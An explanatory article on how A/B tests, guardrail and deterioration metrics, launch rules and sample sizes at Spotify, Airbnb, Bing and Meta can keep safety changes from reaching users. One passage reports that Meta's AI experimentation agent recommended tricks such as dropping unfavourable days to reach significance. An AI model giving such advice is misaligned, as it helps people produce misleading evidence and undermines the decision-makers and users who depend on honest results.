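# How A/B tests and launch metrics decide whether safety changes reach users

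## Online experiments, staged rollouts and safety changes

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a changed version of a product and compares their behaviour with that of users who keep the old one. Companies that run search engines, social networks, travel sites and streaming services use these tests to decide which changes to release. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are on average alike in every other respect, so the company can attribute a clear difference in behaviour to the change.

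Online platforms with over 10 million monthly users usually run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The paper cites about 100,000 a year for Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" for Meta. Microsoft's stated aim, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Experimentation Platform*, is to A/B test every change in every product.

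A safety change is a product or model change whose main purpose is to reduce harm to users or others. If a company launches only changes that raise or preserve how much people use the product, a safety change has to pass the same test as a new button. Some safety changes reduce use, since a feed with less sensational material may hold attention for less time. Such a change can fail the test even when it works as its designers intended.

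### From idea to full release

A feed orders posts by a score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the core of a typical score as a weighted sum of predictions, such as the chance that the user will click on the post. A team might propose to show less clickbait, meaning posts whose headlines promise more than the article delivers, by lowering the score of every post that a classifier (a model trained to sort posts into categories) marks as clickbait.

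Engineers first test a change offline on stored data, without showing it to users. They can measure how often the classifier is right and how the order of past feeds would have changed. Most ideas go no further. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes this process at the Chinese games company NetEase, where AI agents propose, code and evaluate changes to the recommendations in a gaming-community app. It reports 1,586 completed evaluations over several months and nine launch reviews that documented gains with real users. Agents make trials easy to run, so a human team would probably discard fewer ideas, but human teams also test many more ideas than they launch.

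At Meta, new products and features also pass a risk review, which looks for privacy, safety, security and legal problems before launch. Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. In most cases AI does the first pass and experts check it. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) had reported, based on internal documents, that Meta was considering automated reviews even for AI safety, youth risk and violent or false content. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for novel and complex issues. The review looks for problems a new feature might cause, not for reasons to launch a safety proposal that did badly in a test.

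Before the test starts, the team writes down a hypothesis and the metrics that could disprove it. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, a series of posts by the company's testing specialists, recommends that every experiment in a product also report a common set of metrics. These include measures of satisfaction and engagement, along with guardrail metrics, which a change may not worsen by more than a set amount. The clickbait team would therefore have to report these metrics as well as its own measures of clickbait. The posts also warn that a team can hardly prove or disprove a claimed benefit that no metric measures, which applies to safety work too.

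An experimentation platform, the software that runs the test, then assigns users to versions. It typically computes each user's version from their identifier and a random seed, so they see the same one on every visit. It logs what people do, computes the metrics for both groups and flags results that need attention. One standard flag is a sample ratio mismatch. If the plan called for two equal groups and one is larger than chance would explain, something has gone wrong in the assignment or the logging, and the team usually cannot trust any of the metrics.

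In a staged rollout, the company releases the change to growing shares of users and checks the metrics at each step. In its posts, Microsoft suggests starting with staff or beta testers, then moving to 1% of general traffic, then 5%, then 10%. Small early steps limit the damage if the change is bad, but they make modest effects hard to see. Microsoft says its tests typically last seven days, and Sigerson and colleagues found that test lengths across the industry range from three days to three months.

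At NetEase, the team then takes its evidence to a meeting called Launch Review, which considers offline results, effects on users, guardrails and code readiness before deciding whether to grant full traffic. Other companies have looser processes. The workshop participants agreed that experimental estimates are one of several inputs to the decision, alongside judgements about drawbacks and benefits that aggregate metrics miss.

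After launching a change, a company may keep a holdout, a group of users who go without the change for months so that the company can measure its long-term effects. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the metrics that inform a launch, which usually come from tests of one to two weeks, and the metrics that teams use as goals, which they measure against a holdout over six to twelve months.

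Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout" gave opposite results after one month and after two years. The company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the quality terms that push down poor content. The terms against clickbait and ad-filled pages had the biggest impact. After one month, these users were more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (posts shown), but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A company that looked only at the first month would have concluded that the clickbait terms reduced activity.

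### Reading a test result

Suppose 100,000 users get the feed with less clickbait (the treatment group) and another 100,000 keep the old one (the control group). On a given day, 49,700 people in the treatment group open the app, or 49.7%, compared with 50,000 in the control group, or 50.0%. The team's scorecard would show a fall of 0.3 percentage points. This is an estimate of the average treatment effect, which is the average difference that a change makes per user.

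A different random draw of users would have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. The 95% interval in the example runs from a fall of 0.74 points to a rise of 0.14. If the company repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. The interval in the example includes zero, so analysts would call the result not statistically significant. The change may still have had an effect, since the data are also consistent with a loss more than twice as large as the estimate.

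Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the new feed really causes a 0.3-point drop, a test with 100,000 users in each group would detect it only about 27% of the time. With a million users in each group, power rises to about 99%, and the interval around the same estimate would run from a 0.44-point drop to a 0.16-point drop. A very large platform can therefore measure small losses in use with some confidence, but it may have much more trouble measuring a reduction in a harm that few users encounter.

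The arithmetic holds only if the team chose its metric and dates in advance. Someone who searches enough metrics or date ranges will find a favourable result by luck. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent that helps Meta's staff with their tests recommended tricks such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings in a number of sessions. Some employees also asked it whether any seven-day period would show a significant gain. The Meta team now audits completed sessions for such requests. A team proposing a safety change can likewise search for a harm metric that improved, and an opponent can search for an engagement metric that fell.

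### What integrity teams propose

At many platforms, the proposal to demote clickbait would come from an integrity team, which works to reduce harmful content and behaviour. Other companies call this work trust and safety, community safety or anti-abuse. The Integrity Institute is a professional body for these workers. Its statement *Mission & Vision* lists engineers, data scientists, designers, researchers and policy specialists among them, and their concerns include spam, hoaxes, harassment, child safety, human trafficking and counter-terrorism.

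Integrity teams use A/B tests themselves. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, 2023), a report for the British regulator Ofcom, compared ways to find out whether a design choice exposes users to illegal or harmful material. User surveys and counts of harmful views describe what people see, while an experiment can also show that a particular design choice caused it. However, experiments require large stores of data, a testing platform and skilled staff, which the smallest services are unlikely to have.

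One kind of change these teams propose is a ranking demotion, like the one against clickbait, which leaves a post in place but shows it to fewer people. Services often demote "borderline" content, which is harmful and comes close to breaking their rules but doesn't. YouTube has also lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style.

Safer defaults change the settings users start with. For example, a service might make every new teenager's account private unless someone switches it to public. Friction and reminders add a step or a message, such as a prompt to open an article before sharing it or a suggestion to take a break after an hour of scrolling. Account limits cap what one account can do in a given time, such as how many strangers it can message or how many people it can invite to a group. These limits mostly affect a small number of very active accounts, while a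 new default can affect every new user.

The remaining kind of change is to the behaviour of an AI assistant. The company trains the model further, or rewrites the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, so that it refuses a dangerous request or stops flattering the user. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot makers, like designers who adjust a feed's ranking, may have to guess at the long-run effects of these changes from a short test.

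### Four degrees of automation

When a safety change never reaches users, people inside and outside the company may blame "the metrics." That explanation can refer to four different events, which differ in how much of the decision a person made.

In an automatic stop or rollback, software ends a test or withdraws a change without waiting for a person to decide. Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, describe a controller that widens a test in stages and shuts it down if a metric falls by more than 20% in the first 24 hours. The fall must also be statistically significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less, so that chance alone rarely triggers a shutdown. Teams at Airbnb use the system for over 85% of new experiments, and it has helped prevent dozens of incidents. Microsoft reports a similar shutdown after a bug in a test on its search engine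 Bing sent users to an error page.

These systems are meant to catch breakage. The clickbait demotion in the example cut daily use from 50.0% to 49.7%, a relative fall of 0.6%, which is far too small to reach Airbnb's threshold. Companies can set tighter limits. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, lets the owner of each app-quality metric choose a tolerance, and pauses or blocks a rollout that exceeds it. Still, anyone who claims that an automatic stop ended a safety change needs evidence that the threshold was low enough for the change to trigger it.

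With a platform recommendation, the software calculates whether a change should ship, and a person decides whether to follow the recommendation. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the version used at the music service Spotify. In one example, for a change meant to increase minutes of music played, the platform checks that music listening rose, podcast listening did not suffer, crashes did not increase and the two groups had the right sizes. It then uses a formal launch rule to combine the results into a "shipping recommendation". The choice of metrics matters because a safety change whose benefit appears in none of them can at best get a neutral result.

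Even companies that use AI for much of the work around a launch tend to leave the launch decision to people. Meta's testing agent retrieves and diagnoses results, and the experimenters make the decision. Almost half of the requests were simply for results, although Daley and colleagues had expected demand for automated decisions. The instructions for *AgentX* (2026), a system of AI agents that improves recommendations at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, forbid the agent to create an A/B test on its own or to trigger a gradual rollout automatically.

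A manager who applies a metric standard has more discretion. The manager reads the results and rejects the change because a metric fell, following either a written rule or custom. Microsoft acknowledges that there is no standard way to weigh a gain in one metric against a loss in another; Bing dealt with this by fixing the weights in advance. NetEase's reviewers block a launch that breaches a protected metric, however large the gain elsewhere. Such rules limit the manager's discretion but don't remove it, because someone chose the standard and could grant an exception. The usual evidence for such a decision is emails, meeting notes and testimony, which may show whether anyone asked for an exception.

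Finally, a team can drop a proposal before any test because it expects a bad result. An engineer who has watched several demotions fail may not write the next one, and a manager may refuse to allocate engineering time. Automated offline screening can have a similar effect. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes AI agents at YouTube that try out ranking changes on stored data. The changes that pass are then tested live against the company's main business metrics. A safety change that performs poorly on the stored data might never reach users.

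Untested proposals are the hardest of the four to study. They have no treatment group or confidence interval, only someone's forecast, and Facebook's holdout showed that a forecast from early results can get even the direction of an effect wrong. These proposals also don't appear in a company's archive of experiments, so a count of failed tests understates how many safety changes the company's metrics kept from users.

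## How test results become a decision to launch or stop

An A/B test produces results on many metrics, and the results often conflict. For example, complaints and time spent may both fall, or one feature may draw users away from another. A launch rule turns these results into a decision. Spotify has published its rule with the formulas, so anyone can work out how it would apply to a safety change.

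### Spotify's four kinds of metric

Let δ (delta) be the true average effect of a change on a metric, the treatment group's average minus the control group's. To keep the signs simple, suppose higher values are always better. Schultzberg and colleagues sort metrics into four kinds and give each its own test.

A success metric is one the team hopes to improve. The team starts by assuming that the change had no effect on the metric or made it worse, then tests for evidence of an improvement. For a guardrail metric, the team sets a non-inferiority margin, *m*, the largest fall it will tolerate, and tests for evidence that the true effect is better than −*m*. A deterioration metric has no margin, and the team tests for evidence of any fall. Quality metrics measure the experiment itself, including whether the groups are the planned sizes and whether they differed before the change.

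| Kind of metric | Starting assumption | Evidence the test looks for | Condition for shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | δ ≤ 0 | δ > 0 | Found for at least one metric |
| Guardrail | δ ≤ −*m* | δ > −*m* | Found for every metric |
| Deterioration | δ ≥ 0 | δ < 0 | Found for no metric |
| Quality | The experiment ran as planned | A fault in the experiment | Found in no test |

The platform recommends shipping only if the results meet all four conditions. Drug trials similarly use some outcomes to measure whether a drug works and others to measure whether it is safe. Those safety outcomes protect the patient, whereas a guardrail in an A/B test can protect users from harm but also the company's engagement or revenue.

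A deterioration test flags a change only if the data show harm, while a guardrail test passes a change only if the data rule out a loss larger than a set margin. *Guardrail metrics with non-inferiority margins*, a lesson for users of Spotify's testing platform, gives an example in which purchases per visitor fall by 0.2%, with a 95% interval from −0.7% to 0.3%. A deterioration test does not flag this change, because the interval includes zero. The change also passes a guardrail test with a margin of 1%, because the whole interval is above −1%. It would fail with a margin of 0.5%, because the interval includes losses of up to 0.7%. Even a harmless change can fail a guardrail test in this way if the test has too few users.

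Teams can leave the margin out, in which case the platform checks the guardrail only for deterioration. Spotify advises against relying on this check, because in a small enough test almost any result will look neutral. It tells teams to choose a margin based on how large a loss the business can accept and how small a loss the test can reliably rule out. Because a confidence interval narrows with the square root of the number of users, a team that halves its margin needs about four times as many users.

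A metric can have more than one role. Spotify, for example, also tests every success and guardrail metric for deterioration, and it adds certain critical business metrics to all experiments as deterioration metrics. *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026) describes "global guardrails" that every experiment must monitor, such as app stability and core engagement. Teams can choose their own success metrics. As a result, the platform checks every safety change for lost engagement, even if the test includes no metric that could show a gain in safety.

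The results page then shows one of four labels, which Spotify explains in *The Spotlight*. "Ship" means the results meet the conditions. "Continue" means no success metric has improved yet and nothing has gone wrong. "End" means the test had enough data to find the expected improvement but didn't. "Abort" means a quality check failed or some metric deteriorated significantly. Once the experiment is over, "Continue" and "End" both become "Don't ship". Before a team follows a "Ship" label, Spotify asks it to consider whether the effect is big enough to matter and whether it could be a temporary response to novelty.

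### Why one gain is enough but every guardrail must pass

A team needs only one good reason to launch a change. For example, an update that increases music listening doesn't also have to increase podcast listening. But a single serious side effect, such as frequent crashes, is enough to stop the launch. The decision rule follows this logic, which affects how often the rule leads to the wrong decision.

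If a team tests five independent success metrics at the 5% level each, a useless change has a 23% chance of producing a false positive on at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵). Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of success metrics, so each of the five is tested at the 1% level. Guardrails don't need this correction because a change must pass all of them. A change that truly breaches one guardrail has at most a 5% chance of passing that test by luck, and its chance of passing all the tests can't be higher than that.

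When a safety change must pass every guardrail, each engagement or revenue guardrail the company adds makes a harmless change less likely to pass. Suppose each guardrail test has 80% power to confirm that the change does no harm. If the guardrails are independent, the chance of passing all *G* of them is 0.8 to the power *G*, which is about 33% with five guardrails and 11% with ten.

The remedy is to give each test more power. The paper sets the power of every success and guardrail test at 1 − β/(*G* + 1), where β is the acceptable chance of rejecting a good change and *G* is the number of guardrails. With β at 20% and five guardrails, each test needs about 97% power. By the standard sample-size formula, that takes roughly twice as many users as 80% power does.

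Schultzberg and colleagues checked the effect by simulating 100,000 experiments per scenario, each with five success metrics, five guardrails and four further deterioration and quality tests. When the metrics were independent and the change was good, the uncorrected rule recommended shipping it only 26% of the time, compared with 86% with the corrections. The problem is usually less severe in practice because real metrics tend to be somewhat correlated. When all the success and guardrail metrics were almost perfectly correlated, even the uncorrected rule recommended shipping the good change 62% of the time. Without correction, the four deterioration and quality tests alone produced at least one false alarm in 18% of runs.

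Larger tests use up traffic that other teams want. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that more than 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the company's mobile home screen in a single year, and that the company constantly struggles to test more ideas with higher precision. According to Schultzberg and colleagues, experimenters hesitate to add some metrics as guardrails because the required sample is too large. They may still consider those metrics when they decide, but without controlling the risk of error. Experimenters probably treat measures of rare harms this way.

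In the two parts of Spotify that run about 80% of its experiments, only about 12% of tests find a winner, meaning that at least one success metric improves and no metric shows a regression. Rydberg reports that 42% of Spotify's experiments are rolled back "after guardrail metrics detect regressions", but later describes the 42% as changes that either failed to improve their target metric or made something else worse, so it is unclear how many of them a guardrail stopped. Neither figure separates safety changes from the rest, but when only 12% of tests succeed, a failed test of a safety change is weak evidence of a bias against safety work.

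### A single combined score

A company can also reduce a test's results to one number before it decides. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, call this number the overall evaluation criterion (OEC), which can be a single metric or a weighted combination of metrics. In one of their examples, Microsoft's MSN property site tested six designs for a box that sent visitors to partner sites, using average revenue per user as the OEC. The winning design raised revenue by almost 10%.

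With a weighted score, a gain on one metric can make up for a loss on another. Under Spotify's rule, a significant deterioration in one metric blocks a recommendation to launch, however large the gains on others. In principle, a safety change that worsens another metric is therefore more likely to pass under a weighted score, provided that safety is in the score and has enough weight.

It is hard to choose a score that rises only when the product gets better. An experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing once had a bug that showed users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user went up by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's senior executives had long-term goals for its share of all search queries and for revenue per search, so the bug looked like a large improvement by the most obvious measures.

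The explanation is simple. People who got bad results searched again, which raised the number of queries. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads now looked relevant by comparison. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere. They then break the number of queries per month into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

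The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so the first term can't be used to compare the versions. Queries per session should usually fall if the search engine improves, because people find what they want sooner, but a fall can also mean that they gave up. Satisfied users should come back more often, so Bing made the remaining term, sessions per user, a key component of its OEC. It also decided to seek higher revenue only where engagement measures such as sessions per user did not get worse.

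Bing applied a criterion of this kind when it tested adding extra links to ads. The change had to raise average revenue per user without degrading key measures of user engagement. As first tested, the links raised revenue but degraded user metrics, so they failed. The engagement guardrail protected users from a change that would have made money while making the product worse for them. This is a good reason to have such guardrails, and using them doesn't necessarily mean a company puts engagement ahead of users' interests.

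But the corrected score assumes that people return to a search engine more often because it helped them. If a company applied the score to a feature that helps people use their phones less, a drop in sessions would count as a failure even when users wanted that.

Schultzberg and colleagues have practical objections to combined scores. Designing one takes long research and broad agreement within the company, and a large company may be too diverse for a single score. Experimenters may struggle to understand a result that mixes many outcomes. Spotify's rule avoids the need to agree on weights by ruling out trade-offs between metrics. When a team wants to accept a small drop in usage for a large reduction in harm, the formula doesn't help, so a person has to decide.

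### Escalation and automatic shutdown at Airbnb

Airbnb uses guardrails to decide which changes need discussion. The aim is to catch changes that help one team's metrics while hurting another's, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb*, a news report based on an article by Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara. Each change must pass up to three guardrails.

A change fails Airbnb's impact guardrail if the measured drop in a metric exceeds the escalation threshold, *t*. The power guardrail requires enough data to keep the standard error, a measure of the estimate's random variation, below a set fraction of *t*, for example 0.8 × *t*. Without it, a team could run a tiny experiment and hope that random variation hid a harmful effect. The third guardrail flags any statistically significant negative effect, however small. Airbnb can apply it to especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

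A change that fails a guardrail is escalated to the affected teams and other stakeholders, who analyse the result further before the change can go ahead. The system flags about 25 experiments a month. The review stops about five of them and lets the other 20 or so continue. InfoQ gives no separate figures for safety changes, which might be stopped more or less often than average.

The threshold can also depend on how many users are in the experiment. Smaller experiments produce noisier estimates and would have to run longer to pass the power guardrail, so Airbnb can give them a higher *t*. For example, a safety change that applies only to new accounts might get a higher *t* than one that applies to everyone.

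These guardrails are more lenient than Spotify's in that they can pass a change even when the data don't rule out a loss larger than *t*. Suppose *t* is 0.5% and the standard error is 0.39%, just within the limit. If the measured effect is zero, the change passes, although the 95% interval reaches down to about −0.76%. The same result would fail a Spotify guardrail with a 0.5% margin.

Safe Deploys, Airbnb's near-real-time system, can widen or end an experiment without a meeting. It shuts down an experiment when a metric shows a statistically significant fall of more than 20%. One program reads a stream of user events, matches each event to the version that the user saw, and writes the results to storage about every five minutes. Another computes the metrics for each group, which the system's controller uses to decide whether to widen or end the experiment. After 24 hours, Airbnb switches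 to slower, more complete calculations.

Before the system existed, nearly a quarter of Airbnb's teams expanded their experiments to more users by hand, checking the metrics at each step. According to Lin and colleagues, these checks often missed harmful effects that were statistically significant but not obvious on a graph. The developers expected resistance to the new system because teams would give up some control and a false alarm could force them to restart a test. Airbnb has since extended the system to feature flags (switches that turn a feature on or off) and to releases of new code. A safety change shipped either way could therefore still face an automatic check.

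Spotify's *What is an Auto-Rollback?* recommends automatic reversal only for metrics where it is clear what counts as worse, and human review where the result needs interpretation. More crashes are clearly worse, but less time spent on a social network may be good for some users. Spotify also suggests requiring stronger evidence to reverse a change automatically than to alert a person, such as a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05.

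The monitoring company Datadog sells a rollout system that doesn't make this distinction. It automatically pauses or stops a release after any statistically significant adverse change in a guardrail metric. If a customer chose sessions per user as the guardrail, such a system could stop a safety change because of a drop far smaller than 20%.

### A break reminder under these rules

Suppose a social network tests a reminder to take a break after an hour of scrolling. Sessions per user fall by 0.8%, with a 95% interval from −1.1% to −0.5%. Sessions per user is a guardrail metric with a margin of 0.5%. These figures are invented and don't describe Instagram's break reminder.

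Under Spotify's rule the reminder fails three of the four conditions. The guardrail test requires the whole interval to lie above −0.5%, and none of it does. The reminder fails the deterioration test because the whole interval is below zero. It also has no success metric that improved, unless someone defined one for safety. The experiment can still pass the fourth condition, the quality tests. The platform would label the result "Abort", which Spotify explains as statistical evidence that a change "is harming something you care about", even though the reminder is meant to reduce harm.

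If the team did define a safety metric, and use of the app after midnight fell by 6%, the reminder would meet the success condition but still fail on sessions. Widening the margin to 1.2% would let it pass the guardrail test, but the deterioration test would still detect the fall in sessions. To get a "Ship" label, the company would have to exempt sessions from the deterioration test or remove them from the experiment's metrics.

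A weighted score could lead to a different decision. One such score is the percentage change in sessions plus *w* times the percentage reduction in late-night use. The reminder scores −0.8 + 6*w*, which is positive if *w* is above about 0.13. The company would therefore launch it if it valued a 1% cut in late-night use at more than about a 0.13% rise in sessions. This makes the disagreement explicit, although someone still has to justify the value of *w*.

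If Airbnb used the same 0.5% as its escalation threshold, the reminder would fail the impact guardrail and go to a review. It would also fail the guardrail against significant negative effects if that guardrail covered sessions. It would pass the power guardrail, because the standard error is about 0.15% and the limit is 0.4%. Safe Deploys would not react to a loss this small.

A smaller loss might seem safe. Suppose a gentler reminder lowers sessions by only 0.2%, well inside the 0.5% margin. Whether it passes depends on the size of the test:

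| Relative number of users | 95% interval for sessions | Guardrail test, margin 0.5% | Deterioration test | Result under Spotify's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8% to 0.4% | Fails | Finds no fall | Blocked |
| About 6 | −0.45% to 0.05% | Passes | Finds no fall | Can ship if a success metric improves |
| 36 | −0.3% to −0.1% | Passes | Finds a fall | Blocked |

(Spotify's paper uses one-sided tests, so its exact cut-offs differ a little from the ends of a 95% interval. The difference changes none of these results.)

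The small test can't rule out a loss greater than the margin. The large test shows that the loss is within the margin, but also that it is real. In this last case, Spotify says the metric "has deteriorated in relation to zero" and concludes that the feature is not safe to launch. A change that causes a loss within the margin can therefore pass only if the test isn't precise enough to detect that loss.

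Schultzberg and colleagues explain in an appendix why they test guardrails twice. Experimenters choose their own margins and often find the choice hard, so the deterioration test protects the company against margins that are unnecessarily large. The two tests can conflict because an experiment has one sample size for all its metrics. The team must make it large enough for the noisiest metric, which gives the other tests more power than planned. The tests could not conflict if each guardrail test had exactly its planned power and the company set the deterioration test's false-alarm rate below the guardrail test's chance of missing a good change.

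If a safety team's success metric is a rare harm, such as reports of threats, it needs a very large test to show an improvement, and a test that large will also detect a tiny loss of sessions. Running the test longer may not make the results more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the confidence interval didn't narrow as an experiment ran longer. The team may need to assign more users from the start.

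There is a reasonable case for blocking small losses. Rydberg warns that a 0.2% decrease in a metric nobody is watching can look harmless, but such losses add up over many launches. Fifty launches that each lower a metric by 0.2% would together lower it by almost 10%. This argument is strongest for metrics like crash rates, where no user benefits from the loss. It is weaker for sessions, because users may not have wanted some of the lost sessions.

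A safety change that is neutral for engagement is easier to launch. Spotify's *Rollouts* describes a gradual release that uses only guardrail metrics, so the team doesn't need to show an improvement. The mathematics in the paper also covers this case, with the required power changed to 1 − β/*G* because there is no success test to pass. The company uses similar reasoning for infrastructure work, which it may ship on a neutral result. A better filter for spam links might qualify, but the break reminder would not because it fails on the guardrail.

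Someone at the company would then have to decide whether to launch it anyway. Rydberg treats a failed guardrail as a reason to investigate and lists several questions, including whether the metric is causally connected to value for users or is "a proxy that might not matter". That question is central for a break reminder, because the feature may have been meant to reduce sessions.

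## Why safety changes tend to score badly in A/B tests

The break reminder reduced sessions in its test, and the drop in late-night use counted only if someone had defined a metric for it. Many safety changes are in a similar position. Harmful material can hold attention, so removing it may reduce engagement. Serious harms are rare, so a reduction is hard to detect. Some harms also appear after the test ends or affect people outside the treatment group. A company that launches whatever raises engagement could therefore make its product less safe over many launches, even if nobody there objects to safety changes. Whether that happens depends on how often the changes that raise engagement also raise harm, and results from field experiments differ.

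### Harmful material can hold attention

A feed that ranks by predicted engagement scores a post higher if more people are likely to reply, whether out of interest or anger. Suppose 5% of viewers reply to a hostile post and 3% reply to a neighbour's holiday photo. If the company demotes the hostile post and shows the photo instead, it loses about two replies per hundred views, and the loss appears in the test immediately.

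*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose with those in a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely values spread around their average), and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers felt angrier after reading the tweets the algorithm chose but also slightly happier, so it was not simply selecting unpleasant posts.

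According to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that engagement rises on average as a post comes closer to breaking the rules, even when people say afterwards that they dislike it. Developers of AI assistants face a related problem if users prefer flattering answers.

People may click on some posts that they would prefer not to see, which would weaken a company's argument that people spend time on what they value. The evidence for this is weak and covers only hateful posts. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,120 online participants, some of whom saw more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments,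 an increase of 18%, although clicking earned them nothing. The researchers also asked how much payment participants would want for reading similar posts in a future task. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one, which implies that they would rather avoid it. Profanity made no clear difference.

If a company has already tuned its feed to maximise time spent, almost any other order of posts will reduce time spent, including one that shows fewer recipes. So a drop in engagement after a safety change doesn't prove that harmful material is especially attractive. To test that, researchers would have to compare the safety change with an equally large change that has no effect on harm.

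### Serious harms are rare

The number of users a test needs depends on how much a metric varies between users and how small a change the team wants to detect. Let σ be the metric's SD, *n* the number of users in each group and Δ the true effect. The difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/*n*). For a test at the 5% significance level to have 80% power, Δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance, and the other 0.84 ensure that random variation pulls the result below that line only one time in five. Solving Δ = 2.8√(2σ²/*n*) for *n* gives:

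*n* ≈ 16σ²/Δ²

Suppose users average 10 sessions during a test, with an SD of 10. A 0.5% change is 0.05 sessions, so the test needs 16 × 100 / 0.05² = 640,000 users per group. Suppose also that a serious harm, such as extortion by a stranger, happens to 1 user in 10,000. For a rare yes-or-no outcome, σ² is almost equal to the probability, here 0.0001. A 10% fall is 0.00001, so the test needs 16 × 0.0001 / 0.00001² = 16 million users per group. Detecting the fall in harm takes 25 times as many users as detecting the change in sessions, even though the fall is 20 times as large in relative terms. These figures are illustrative, but the formula applies to any metric.

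If one change has both effects and the company tests it on 640,000 users per group, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the lost sessions and about a 9% chance of detecting the fall in harm. The control group would average 64 cases and the treatment group 58, a gap that chance often produces. The most likely scorecard shows a drop in sessions and no significant fall in harm, even though the change prevents one case in ten.

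For rare harms, the number of cases matters more than the number of users. To detect a relative fall of *r*, a test needs about 16/*r*² cases in the control group, which is 1,600 for a 10% fall. Testing only on people at high risk reduces the number of users needed, but not the number of cases. Running the test longer should help because cases accumulate, but Bing's confidence intervals for several key metrics did not narrow with time. Large effects are much easier to detect. If a change halved the harm, the test would need only 64 control cases, or 640,000 users per group for a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

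Two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, provide real figures for the same calculation. Grüning and Katsaros analysed the trials, which tested filters that hid offensive content and had 50,000 users per group. In the control group of the first trial, users wrote an average of 0.012 comments that other members reported as hurtful or harmful. The standard deviation was more than 30 times the average, because most people wrote no such comments and a few wrote several.

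| Metric | Mean | SD | Change to detect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions (invented example) | 10 | 10 | 0.5% | 640,000 |
| Harm to 1 user in 10,000 (invented example) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10% | 16 million |
| Sessions on Nextdoor | 25.0 | 37.9 | 10% | About 3,700 |
| Offensive comments written on Nextdoor | 0.012 | 0.403 | 10% | About 1.8 million |

By this formula, the Nextdoor trial could reliably detect a change in offensive comments only if the change was at least about 60% of the control group's average. The trial found no significant effect on how many offensive comments people wrote, but this is only weak evidence against a modest effect.

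### Harms that appear after the test

A typical A/B test at Microsoft lasts seven days. Ofcom's *Evaluating online safety measures* (2024), a discussion paper by Britain's online safety regulator, notes that a safety measure's effects could take time to emerge, which is a reason to evaluate it after it has been in place for a while. For example, someone who meets a blackmailer through a friend suggestion may not receive a threat until weeks later.

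A short test can record the sessions lost to a safety change from the first day but miss most of the harm the change prevents. Suppose a harm appears an average of 90 days after exposure, with the same chance of appearing each day until it does. A test that exposes users for seven days and then stops counting would record about 4% of the cases that the exposure eventually causes. If 1 user in 10,000 eventually suffers the harm, detecting a 10% fall would take more than 400 million users per group, compared with 16 million if the test counted every case.

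The company could keep counting cases after the test ends, as long as it waits before giving both groups the same version. Ofcom also recommends tracking early signs during the launch. These usually measure the risk of harm, such as how often users come across harmful material, so the company has to assume that less exposure will lead to less harm.

The effect on engagement can also change over time, as it did in Facebook's holdout. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. In a six-week field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, a browser extension hid toxic posts, and the loss of engagement stayed stable from week to week.

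A short test can also make a safety change look better than it is. Ofcom warns that some users may try to get around a safety measure and end up seeing more harmful material. If they need a few weeks to find a way around it, a short test won't measure that harm.

### Harms to people outside the treatment group

An A/B test that compares individual users correctly predicts the effect of a full launch only if the version one user gets doesn't affect other users. When it does, statisticians call the effect interference. Interference is common on social networks because people see and respond to what others post.

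Suppose a network limits how many strangers an account can message, and the limit cuts the abusive messages an account sends by 20%. The company applies the limit to a random half of accounts. Both groups receive about half of their messages from limited accounts, so abuse received falls by 10% in both. The test therefore shows no difference in abuse received, although a full launch would cut it by 20%. The limited accounts also send fewer messages of all kinds, which the test records as lost engagement in the treatment group alone.

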